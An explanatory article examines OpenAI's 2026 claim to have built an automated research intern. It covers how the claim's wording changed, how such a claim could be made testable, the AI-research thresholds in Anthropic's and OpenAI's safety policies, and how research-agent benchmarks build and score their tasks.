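# Automated research interns: how the claim is defined, tested, supervised and measured

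## What is meant by an automated research intern

An automated research intern is an AI system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The phrase comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose leaders said in October 2025 that they hoped to have one by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had one. The claim matters to people outside the company because the research is chiefly about building, training and testing new AI models. If AI systems do a growing share of this work, each improvement might speed up the next, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. An intern could be a modest or a fairly large step towards that, depending on what the word "intern" covers.

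### Agents, scaffolds and supervision

The intern is an agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold. The language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, including computer code. The scaffold, also called a "harness", is ordinary software that connects the model to tools, stores notes for it and supplies standing instructions. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold runs the commands it writes and returns the output as new text, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or someone stops it. Codex is OpenAI's agent for programming work.

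Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a model learns faster when the easy examples in its training data come first. The agent changes the code that orders the data, starts a small training run, fixes an error, restarts the run and some hours later returns a chart with a paragraph of explanation. The researcher has written no code, but she chose the question and told the agent what to compare. If she had checked after an hour and seen that the two runs being compared also differed in length, she would have corrected the agent, and that would count as an intervention. Somebody still has to check whether the chart is right. Supervision can mean any of this human work, so the phrase "under human direction" may describe an agent that needs only a short instruction at the start or one that needs a colleague's help all day.

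### A researcher's week

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that carried the September announcement, describes what the company's researchers do. They think up a possible improvement to a model, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into a main training run. A failure at any point can delay everything else. OpenAI sorts this work using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. The scheme has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A researcher's week might begin with a meeting about which idea deserves computing time, continue with two days of coding and a training run that crashes overnight, and end with a morning studying charts and writing a note to colleagues.

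Much of this work differs from what outsiders picture as science. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A task that would take a researcher a few days may therefore involve making a discovery or finding a fault in a data pipeline. Both are useful, but readers tend to associate "research" with discovery.

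According to the company's records, its researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code in January 2026. By August agents were producing more in every category, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken down, and one team stopped holding them.

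Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar distinction from his own experience in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he said that AI now finishes experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". In Epoch's terms, he delegated much of "build" and "run" and kept "decide" and "design" for himself.

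### Why "intern"

A human intern in a laboratory is usually a student who stays for a few months. Someone else picks the problem, explains it, and checks the result before anybody relies on it. The intern may be very able, but the job is an internship because another person remains responsible for the question and the answer.

Pachocki came close to explaining the choice of the word "intern" on a podcast in April 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). The host asked how OpenAI would know that it had reached intern level, and what piece of work he would look at. Pachocki said that an intern differs from a fully automated researcher in how long it can work mostly autonomously and in how specific its task has to be, but he did not give a test. His examples of suitable tasks were trying a particular idea for improving the models or for running an evaluation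 differently. He did not expect to have a system that year that people could simply tell to "solve alignment" (alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend).

Later in the same conversation, Pachocki linked the length of a task to how specific it is. A mathematical problem that needs a year of work can have a perfectly clear criterion of success and still leave open what to do on the first day. Long tasks become vague because whoever does them has to invent the intermediate steps and judge whether half-finished work is any good. If he is right, a system that manages three-day tasks has had to make some choices that nobody spelled out for it, and "well-defined" is a matter of degree.

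### From the livestream to the announcement

OpenAI made its goal public in a livestream on 28 October 2025, according to a viewer's notes on the forum LessWrong, *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety*. In the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki speaks of having research interns that can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, with the help of a great deal of computing power, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He estimated that the models of that autumn could do tasks that take people about five hours, and pointed to their results in programming competitions. Three eight-hour days would be roughly five times as long, and competition problems are clearly stated and have known answers, unlike most research problems.

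Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the first goal an "intern-level AI research assistant" and the second a "legitimate AI researcher". He added that the company might be totally wrong and had badly missed goals before. He thought "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for what OpenAI is trying to build, had come to mean too many things, and that it was more useful to commit to an automated researcher by a date and say what that means. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the September goal as AI research "on the level of a research intern". This describes the system's ability, whereas Pachocki had described its effect on the people around it.

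In March 2026 Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review interviewed Pachocki. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes an "autonomous AI research intern" that would handle tasks of a few days. Pachocki himself, as quoted by The Decoder, described a system "that you can delegate tasks to". "Autonomous" is the stronger claim, because a person can delegate a task and still supervise the work closely.

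In July, at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, whether the company was making progress towards its automated intern. He said that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern. His answer is weak evidence because he works for the company that sells the model, he did not say which tasks he meant, and a preference also depends on price, speed and the effort of explaining things to a newcomer. Human interns also vary widely, from people who have just entered the field to doctoral students who have published papers.

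Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) linked the announcement to what Altman said on the livestream eleven months earlier. The table shows the wordings side by side.

| Date | Speaker or writer | The intern | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki, livestream | can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | left open |
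| October 2025 | Altman, livestream | "intern-level AI research assistant" | implied by "assistant" |
| March 2026 | Heaven | "autonomous AI research intern", for tasks of a few days | left open |
| March 2026 | Pachocki, in The Decoder | takes tasks that would occupy a person for a few days | delegates the task |
| April 2026 | Pachocki, podcast | works "mostly autonomously" for a limited span | supplies a specific idea |
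| September 2026 | OpenAI | does "well-defined research tasks", some of them worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time | directs |

The length of the task stayed at a few days from March to September, but the task may have become slightly more demanding. The September version measures it by the time "a skilled researcher" would need, where the March version said "a person", and a skilled researcher would get more done in the same few days. Both versions measure human time, so an agent could take an hour or a week to finish such a task and still fit the definition.

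The wording on autonomy has changed. In the spring, Pachocki described a system that would work mostly on its own for some span of time. An agent that a researcher had to correct every few hours would have fit that description poorly, but it easily fits "under human direction". The change matters in practice because OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. Those tasks last about one working day at most, and the text of the announcement gives no such figure for the tasks of several days that the definition singles out.

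On a more charitable reading, the spring and September wordings are compatible. Someone who sets a task and then leaves has directed the work, so an intern that works autonomously on a task set by someone else would satisfy both. OpenAI may have meant this, but the definition also allows the strict reading, which describes a quite different system.

The definition also no longer includes the effect on researchers. It changed from a system that would speed people up, in October 2025, to one that could do certain tasks, by September 2026. A system could do the tasks without speeding anyone up, for instance if checking its work took as long as doing it. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI says its findings are consistent with a common impression inside the company that the tools are meaningfully accelerating research. It also warns that the overall pace of progress will probably lag behind its figures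 for code and experiments.

### The automated researcher planned for 2028

The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the livestream, Pachocki described a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. According to The Decoder, the plan had grown by March 2026 to a group of agents that would tackle hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics. Pachocki compared it to a whole research laboratory inside a data centre.

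The automated research intern and the automated researcher differ in how much a person hands over to them. An intern gets an idea to try, while the automated researcher would get a goal and would have to find the ideas, drop the bad ones and notice when a line of work was leading nowhere. Such open-ended research is hard to score because, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, success is often not immediately clear and researchers have to backtrack or try unconventional approaches. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that the 2028 system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI's own statements are more cautious. Pachocki said in March that people should stay in charge and set the goals, and the September post describes a researcher that works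 "under human supervision".

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on the day of the announcement, Pachocki (2026) puts the automated researcher under the first of the company's three priorities. He argues that keeping people involved in the process of improvement is harder than getting the automation of AI research to work. On that view, "under human direction" partly describes what the intern can do and partly states OpenAI's policy on what it should do. The phrase alone doesn't make clear whether the human is there because the agent would fail without one or because the company prefers to have one.

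### Who decided that the goal had been met

OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, made the measurements and announced the result. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) called this a company grading its own work and added that nobody outside can check it. It also supposes that the figures are probably accurate, which seems fair. Only OpenAI has records of what its researchers ask agents to do, so any first measurement had to come from inside the company. OpenAI also describes its methods as preliminary and qualifies the claim with "according to our measurements". The order of events is a larger problem. The few-days standard was public in March, six months ahead, but none of the earlier statements in the table includes the qualification about human direction, which appears in the announcement that the goal had been met.

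OpenAI says people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its longer account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), calls humans "still central" to AI development, even though by the company's estimate agents now finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* highlights the reasons. Agents remain weak at research judgment and at planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. Checking the intern's results therefore takes substantial work by someone with the skill to do it.

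A Russian news report on the November account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds what OpenAI's specialists said about who came up with the ideas in GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas. Those who work on the first and largest stage of training said they had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another was confident of still being better than the agent at judging which ideas deserve attention, but not at all confident that this would last.

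## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

OpenAI's definition would be hard to prove wrong. Suppose an agent finished one three-day task in forty attempts, while a researcher corrected it every hour and the computing bill exceeded her annual salary. That agent would still meet the definition, because it "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" and at least one of them would have taken a skilled researcher a few days. Nobody at OpenAI has made so weak a claim, but the wording allows it, so two people can agree that the company has its intern and still disagree about nearly everything the intern can do.

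A testable claim must specify five things: which tasks it covers, how long they are, how much direction a person may give, how often the system must succeed, and what it may cost. These depend on each other. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten with hourly corrections may succeed one time in ten without them, so a success rate means little without the other four.

When people train models, they may need to find out why a model's score on an evaluation (a fixed set of problems with a method for scoring the answers) fell after a change in training data. All five are still open for this task, even though it sounds well-defined.

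### Which tasks

A test can use the tasks researchers already give their agents. These tasks are real and plentiful, and OpenAI used them for its own success rates. But researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete, so the success rate partly measures how well they choose tasks. The rate could even fall as agents improve, if researchers start delegating harder tasks.

The alternative is to list everything the job involves and draw tasks from the list. Epoch AI attempts such a list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks and skills, which economists use to estimate which work AI might affect. It is far too coarse for AI research. The closest job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its fifteen tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software,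 which describes almost anything an AI engineer does.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who wrote the proposal, compiled over sixty narrower tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. They sorted them into the six phases that OpenAI later borrowed for its announcement. The fallen score shows what belongs where:

- Decide: somebody concludes that the drop deserves a few days of attention and some computing power, ahead of other work.
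- Design: somebody thinks of possible causes and of experiments that would tell them apart.
- Build: somebody writes the code and prepares the altered data sets.
- Run: somebody starts the training runs and keeps them going.
- Analyse: somebody works out what the results mean.
- Communicate: somebody writes the findings up for the colleagues who have to act on them.

Each phase divides further. "Run" has three subcategories: monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems and getting the run working properly again. An engineer might see the model's error rate jump, work out whether a bad batch of data or a failing chip is responsible, and restart from the last saved copy of the model. This is skilled work, but it fits OpenAI's definition badly. A training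 run may last for weeks, but the work consists of short decisions separated by long waits, and it isn't obvious whether that makes it one task of several weeks or many tasks of ten minutes.

A list like this makes a claim easier to read, because whoever makes the claim can name the phases it covers. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked researchers which parts of their work AI could take over, and they thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. A system that handles "build" and "run" would therefore surprise them much less than one that also handles "design". A claim about an intern could reasonably cover every phase except "decide", since OpenAI says people still set the priorities. But Pachocki said in March that he would not hand over "design" either.

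The list is less useful for computing the percentage of research that AI has automated, because the number of tasks depends on the judgment of Denain and his colleagues. They split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times, and they split more finely where the work needs "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a training recipe. That is sensible, but if they had divided coding into twenty tasks instead of ten, the automated share of research would be higher without any change in what AI can do. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but rejected the idea, partly because writing code for experiments would then appear several times. They also point out that some tasks may vanish. For example, AI systems that have other ways to share results may never need to write a memo of key takeaways.

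Epoch AI published the proposal in a newsletter whose pieces represent only their writers' views. It is a first draft by three people outside the big AI companies, who ask readers to correct it. Within three months, OpenAI used it to describe its own research.

### How long the tasks are

How much work "a few days" covers depends on who is doing it. A researcher who built the data pipeline might find the cause of the fallen score in an afternoon, while an equally skilled colleague from another team might need most of a week, largely to learn how the pipeline works. The colleague is the fairer comparison if the agent also starts without knowing the pipeline. If the agent gets pages of notes about it, the colleague should get them too.

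Time spent waiting for a computer also complicates the measurement of task length. Retraining even a small model can take a night, so a person who starts three runs one after another will finish on the fourth day having done perhaps eight hours of work. A test of what an agent can do should count only the hours of work, because otherwise a slower computer would make the same task longer and the agent's achievement seem more impressive. Someone planning a project might still prefer calendar time.

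Two tasks of equal length can also differ in how much their parts depend on each other. Checking 300 data files for the same fault might take three days, but it is 300 short tasks, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In a three-day investigation, a mistake on the first morning can invalidate all the work that follows. Epoch AI draws a similar contrast between adapting one small model and coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. A claim about days of work should be about investigations, or at least report the two kinds of task separately.

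OpenAI's definition covers tasks of various lengths, "including" those that take a few days, so a thousand one-hour successes and a handful of long ones would satisfy it. Reporting success separately for each range of lengths would fix this, as would computing a time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate.

### How much direction a person may give

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it.

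| Level | Name | What the AI contributes | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | nothing | all of the work |
| 1 | Marginal | an occasional convenience for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a text | works as before |
| 2 | Assists | meaningful speed-ups or improvements to parts of the task | mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | large chunks of the task, under close direction | makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
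| 4 | Leads | most of the task from start to finish, after a high-level request | supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | the whole task from start to finish | little or nothing |

An intern belongs around levels 3 and 4. At level 2 the person is still doing the research with a better tool, and at level 5 the words "under human direction" barely apply. Levels 3 and 4 both fit OpenAI's definition, but a researcher's working day would be very different at each. To investigate the fallen score, a researcher at level 3 would list the possible causes, tell the agent which experiment to run next and draw the conclusion from the charts. At level 4 she would describe the problem in a paragraph, check in occasionally and read the report at the end. Pachocki's phrase from April, "mostly autonomously", suggests level 4.

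Denain and his colleagues call the ratings "quite subjective" and see plenty of room for better methods, such as tests that companies could run internally. Levels 3 and 4, for example, are hard to separate because there is no sharp line between "close direction" and course correction, and the rubric doesn't limit how many corrections a person may make at level 4. Two honest raters could watch the same week of work and disagree by a level. The scale still gives people a common vocabulary, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since used it to rate its own research.

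For a test, counting human interventions is better than rating them. The people running the test can decide beforehand which kinds of help to allow. Granting access to a file is harmless, and answering the agent's factual questions is nearly so, if the answers aren't hints. Telling the agent that it has overlooked something is an intervention, because the person has noticed what the agent should have noticed. Finishing the job for it is a takeover. A test that allows no contact would be the cleanest, but it would be harsher than any human internship, since a good intern asks when the instructions are unclear.

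### How often it must succeed, and at what cost

OpenAI's word is "can", which a single success would satisfy. More natural standards are half the time, four times in five, or nearly always, and the right one depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a success saves T hours of a researcher's work, and every attempt costs her c hours to brief the agent and check the result. Suppose also that a fraction f of the failures get past her check, and that each of these wastes L hours of later work. If p is the success rate, the average gain per attempt in hours is

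p × T − c − (1 − p) × f × L

and the agent is worth using when p is above (c + f × L) / (T + f × L). Take a three-day task, so that T is 24, and four hours for briefing and checking. If she catches every failure, the agent only has to succeed about 17% of the time. Now let a quarter of the failures slip through and let each one waste two weeks, or 80 hours. The agent then has to succeed about 55% of the time. The figures are invented, but the comparison shows how much depends on whether failures are easy to spot. Owen's interviewees asked for a fine-grained assessment of reliability, and an average over easy and hard checks would hide this difference.

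The claim also needs a rule for counting repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time. The higher figure is useful when a program can recognise the right answer. When only a researcher can, they have to read five plausible reports to find the good one, so the fair figure is the success rate of the first attempt, or of whichever attempt the agent submits.

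OpenAI reports that in mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was spending more than $600 a day on running the models, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures use the API prices that outside customers pay, and OpenAI's own costs may well be lower. They also leave out the computing power for the experiments that the agents start, which in AI research may cost more than running the models. A useful cost figure would include that computing power, the person's hours and the failed attempts, since the cost per success doubles if half the attempts fail.

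The claim should also limit how long the agent can take, which the definition doesn't specify. An agent that finds the cause in two hours might be worth paying a lot for, because colleagues are waiting for the answer. One that needs a week could still be worthwhile if it works unattended, but few people would call it a substitute for three days of a researcher's time.

### Thresholds named after employees

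OpenAI was not the first to measure an AI system against a grade of employee. Safety policies at the large AI companies also do this. Anthropic describes the original idea of its policy as "if-then" commitments, under which the company must have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. The company usually judges for itself whether the model has reached that level, so a vague threshold lets it decide when its own obligations begin.

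In October 2024 Anthropic set one such threshold for automated AI research. According to the text quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post on the revised policy, a model would reach the threshold if it could "Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", as judged by its performance on "representative tasks". A model could also reach the threshold by dramatically accelerating AI progress, until Anthropic made these two separate levels in a later revision.

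This threshold is much more demanding than OpenAI's definition, even though an entry-level researcher and an intern sound similar. "Fully automate" corresponds to level 5 and applies to the whole job, including any vague parts. "Remote-only" excludes only work that requires being on site. The quoted wording at least identifies representative tasks as the source of evidence, while OpenAI's definition names no source. It sets no success rate or cost.

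The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February replaces the entry-level researcher threshold with one for systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The working test is whether a model could bring about in one year as much AI progress as took two years between 2018 and 2024. This test concerns a model's effect on the field rather than its abilities. That effect is harder to observe because progress shows up over many months and can also come from extra staff or computing power. Anthropic conceded that it could not yet give highly specific details about which evaluations would decide such questions. The new threshold was part of a larger change to the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had previously promised to pause if it could not put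 the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold that can be met in either of two ways. The first again refers to employees, but now to all of them. The models must be good enough to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Thresholds rarely include a cost limit, and this one excludes a system that replaces a researcher for fifty times her salary. The second is that AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, and the automation of research is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

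OpenAI's threshold comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against how they worked in 2024. The company must then meet a higher security standard. The threshold resembles Pachocki's original goal of an intern that would meaningfully accelerate researchers, because both describe the effect on researchers without listing tasks. Applying it would require knowing how much faster a researcher works with a good human engineer as an assistant, which is hard to measure. OpenAI's September announcement mentions the framework only in connection with cybersecurity and doesn't place the intern on the self-improvement scale.

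The level above "High" is "Critical", which means fully automated AI research. The signs are a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that point OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, another forum post, objects that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement or said how many months "several" is. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.5. It proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. That would specify the task length, the success rate and the judge, but direction and cost would still depend on how the body ran its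 tests. The threshold may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

These texts often describe agents by employee grade, which helps because most readers have met an intern and have some idea of what a mid-career engineer does. But a grade covers several skills that tend to occur together in people. Someone who writes code like an engineer with ten years' experience will usually also notice when a request makes no sense. An agent may have the first skill without the second, in which case no single grade describes it.

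### One task written out

Suppose a team trains a small model twice, before and after changing how it filters the training data, and the score on a mathematics evaluation falls from 71% to 64%. The filter may have removed useful documents, or it may have removed copies of the test questions, in which case the old score was too high and nothing is wrong with the new model. The new model may also be writing its answers in a format that the scoring program can't parse. Finally, the difference may be chance, since two training runs on identical data rarely give identical scores. Each explanation calls for a different response, so acting on the wrong one would waste a lot of work.

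To use this as a test, the examiners prepare twenty versions of the problem. They plant a different cause in most versions and leave only chance variation in a few. Each version would take a skilled researcher who doesn't know the pipeline about 24 hours, not counting computing time. The numbers in the specification are illustrative, but the examiners need to write them down before the first attempt.

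| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Both data sets, the filtering code, both trained models, the evaluation with its scoring program, and the logs of both training runs |
| Deliverable | A report of at most two pages that names the cause, describes the experiment that identifies it and explains why the other candidates fail, with the code to repeat the experiment |
| Acceptance test | The report names the planted cause, or correctly finds none, and a researcher who repeats the main experiment gets a result that supports the same conclusion |
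| Budget | Three days from start to finish, $2,000 for running the agent, twelve small training runs, and four hours of a researcher's time for briefing and checking |
| Allowed interventions | Granting access, and answering up to two factual questions from the agent; any hint, correction or takeover makes the attempt a failure |
| Required success rate | At least 16 of the 20 versions, with one submitted report for each |

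The budget for running the agent is close to what OpenAI's median researcher spends in three days. The limit on interventions puts the test at the upper end of level 4. If the agent needs correction, the examiners can let the attempt continue and record the outcome separately, which gives a second success rate for work done with help.

A claim in this form can fail, because an agent that solves only 15 of the 20 versions misses the standard, however good its reports look. Passing would be limited evidence, since 16 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. It also would not show that the agent could do other research tasks, such as designing a new training method.

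Small changes to the table produce different claims. If the researcher adds a list of four suspects to the inputs, the agent no longer has to think of the causes, and she has done most of the "design" herself. If she may correct the agent once a day, the test drops towards level 3, and a system that fails the strict version might pass easily. Without the limit on training runs, the agent could undo each part of the change in turn and retrain the model each time, which takes a lot of computation but little insight.

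A test is hard to make both precise and realistic. Specifying a task is part of research, so the more carefully the examiners do it, the less research remains for the agent. Even handing over the filtering code gives away where to look. In the team's ordinary work, nobody has planted a cause to compare with the agent's explanation, so the researcher would have to accept the explanation because undoing the suspected change brings the score back. Two different explanations can pass that check, since restoring useful documents raises the score and so does restoring leaked test questions.

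## Building and scoring tasks with a checkable result

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents, and the people who build them mostly take the known answers from finished research. If a published method reached 90% accuracy on a public data set, an agent can work on the same data set, and a program can compute within seconds how close it came to 90%. Here too, people have specified the problem before the agent starts, so a high score is only weak evidence of how well the agent would do on vaguer tasks.

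### From a paper to a task

The work starts with finding suitable problems. For *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) searched public leaderboards, which list the best published result on each data set, for records from 2020 to 2025 on downloadable data. They made about 100 tasks, tried them out and kept 20, which come from 17 machine learning papers. Each task consists of a problem, a data set and a metric. In one task, the agent rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, using a collection of sentence pairs called SICK, and the score is the correlation between its ratings and the correct ones.

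Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) selected papers more strictly for *ResearchGym*. They began with 1,387 papers from leading 2025 conferences and used a language model to extract facts about each, such as whether the code was public and how much memory the experiments needed. Filtering on these facts left 90 papers, from which they picked five by hand. Both teams needed open data, a result that a program can score and experiments that fit on one GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models), which ruled out theoretical papers and month-long training runs.

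Builders package the task's code, data and libraries in a container, a sealed copy of a computer's software that is identical for every attempt. Without one, an agent might lose six hours to two incompatible libraries, a failure that has little to do with research. Garikaparthi and colleagues also put each paper's original method back into its container and found that it still reached roughly the published scores. Every benchmark should have this check, because an agent's failure is not evidence of poor research ability if the known solution fails too.

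How much code the agent starts with largely determines what the task tests. Lupidi and colleagues supply none, so their agents have to write everything from the data loading onwards. ResearchGym gives the agent the original paper's data, scoring scripts and baseline methods, but leaves out the paper's own method. The builders checked by hand that no hint of it remained. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, supply a complete working system and a list of the files that the agent may edit. Such a list also protects the scoring code, provided it excludes that code.

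The tasks also have budgets. An AIRS-Bench attempt lasts 24 hours on one GPU, and a ResearchGym attempt lasts 12 to 24 hours, with $10 to $20 for running the model. Zou and colleagues limit the number of experiments instead. Their agents may run the validation command 100 times, for up to 40 minutes each time, so thinking longer between experiments doesn't use up the budget. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a collection of 140 tasks, also limits the size of the model an agent may build, since a larger model often scores better without any new idea.

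Finally, the builders have to hide the answers that decide the score. An agent needs some feedback while it works, but each time it uses the same data to choose between variants, its score on that data becomes less trustworthy. Suppose an agent tries 100 variants that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each measurement has a random error of about one percentage point. The best of the 100 will appear to reach about 72.5%, but it would score about 70% on fresh data.

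*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers split the available data into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the agent's search and 10% for choosing the final submission. A separate program computed the scores, and the agent never saw the correct answers in the last two portions. They tested the agent on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. With hidden scoring, the agent did better than about 72% of the entrants after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. When it scored its own work, it did better than about 57%, and the extra two days brought no improvement. Its hidden test results kept improving even when it picked its submission using the data that had guided the search, which suggests that it had not simply memorised that data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that self-scoring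 did worse mainly because of noise, since the agent kept building on variants that had scored well through a lucky split of the data.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A forecasting task produces an error that should be small and a classification task an accuracy that should be large, so nobody can average the two directly. Lupidi and colleagues first measure how far a score s is from the best possible score and take a logarithm:

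φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_optimum|

They then place the result between the worst score that any agent got on the task and the best published one:

normalised score = (φ(s_agent) − φ(s_worst)) / (φ(s_best) − φ(s_worst))

The worst run gets 0, a run that equals the published record gets 1, and a better run gets more than 1. The score uses a logarithm, so cutting the remaining error by the same proportion always adds the same amount. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds as much to the score as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, because both remove nine tenths of the mistakes.

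For example, a task might be scored by accuracy, with an optimum of 1. The worst run scored 0.5, the published record is 0.9 and the agent reached 0.8. Their distances from the optimum are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, so φ is about 0.301 for the worst run, 1 for the record and 0.699 for the agent. The agent's normalised score is (0.699 − 0.301) / (1 − 0.301), or about 0.57. A linear scale would give 0.75, because the agent covered three quarters of the distance in percentage points between the worst run and the record. The logarithmic scale gives more weight to the fact that the agent still makes twice as many mistakes as the record.

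Other benchmarks use other scales. ResearchGym divides the agent's score by that of the withheld method. FML-bench takes the gain over the starting code and divides it by the distance between the best and worst scores that are theoretically possible. If the starting code in the example had an accuracy of 0.7, the same piece of work could appear in a report as any of these numbers:

| Scale | Calculation | Result |
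|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym, ratio to the best method | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Linear, from worst run to best method | (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) | 0.75 |
| AIRS-Bench, logarithmic | (0.699 − 0.301) / (1 − 0.301) | 0.57 |
| FML-bench, gain over the starting code | (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0) | 0.10 |

The AIRS-Bench formula has some odd properties. Its zero point is the worst run observed, so a new agent that does even worse raises the other agents' scores. If a new agent had scored 0.2 in the example, the normalized score of the agent with a raw score of 0.8 would have risen from 0.57 to 0.67. An attempt that ends without a valid submission counts as 0, so an average of 0.5 could describe an agent that scores 0.5 on every attempt or one that equals the record half the time and otherwise submits nothing valid. A perfect raw score has no finite normalized value, because the formula would take the logarithm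 of zero.

### What the agent is compared with

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent starts with | What its result is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 270, from 90 papers | the code and data behind the paper | the published results |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | the paper | a rubric based on the paper |
| RE-Bench | 7 | a working solution | 71 attempts by human experts |
| FML-bench | 18 | a complete working system | the method in that system |
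| Anthropic's training-code test | 1 | working code that trains a small model | a skilled person's speedup in four to eight hours |
| AIRS-Bench | 20, from 17 papers | a description and data, no code | the best published score |
| ResearchGym | 5, with 39 sub-tasks | data, scoring scripts and older methods | the paper's withheld method |

Only RE-Bench and the training-code test come close to having a human baseline in the strict sense, in which skilled people do the same task under stated conditions, though people often use the term for everything in the last column. A published record may come from months of work by researchers who chose their own equipment and had no particular interest in the record. When an agent beats the published score in 24 hours, how impressive that is depends on how hard anyone had tried to raise it.

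### Reproducing published work

In CORE-Bench, the agent gets the code and data behind a paper from computer science, social science or medicine, and must rerun the code and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents managed this roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning they scored about as high as its flaws allow. The task is realistic, since a new member of a research group may well spend the first week getting somebody else's code to run. But the agent doesn't have to design the experiment or write the program, so success is mainly evidence about what Epoch AI calls "run". A typical attempt takes two hours and costs about $4, according to figures Garikaparthi and colleagues collected.

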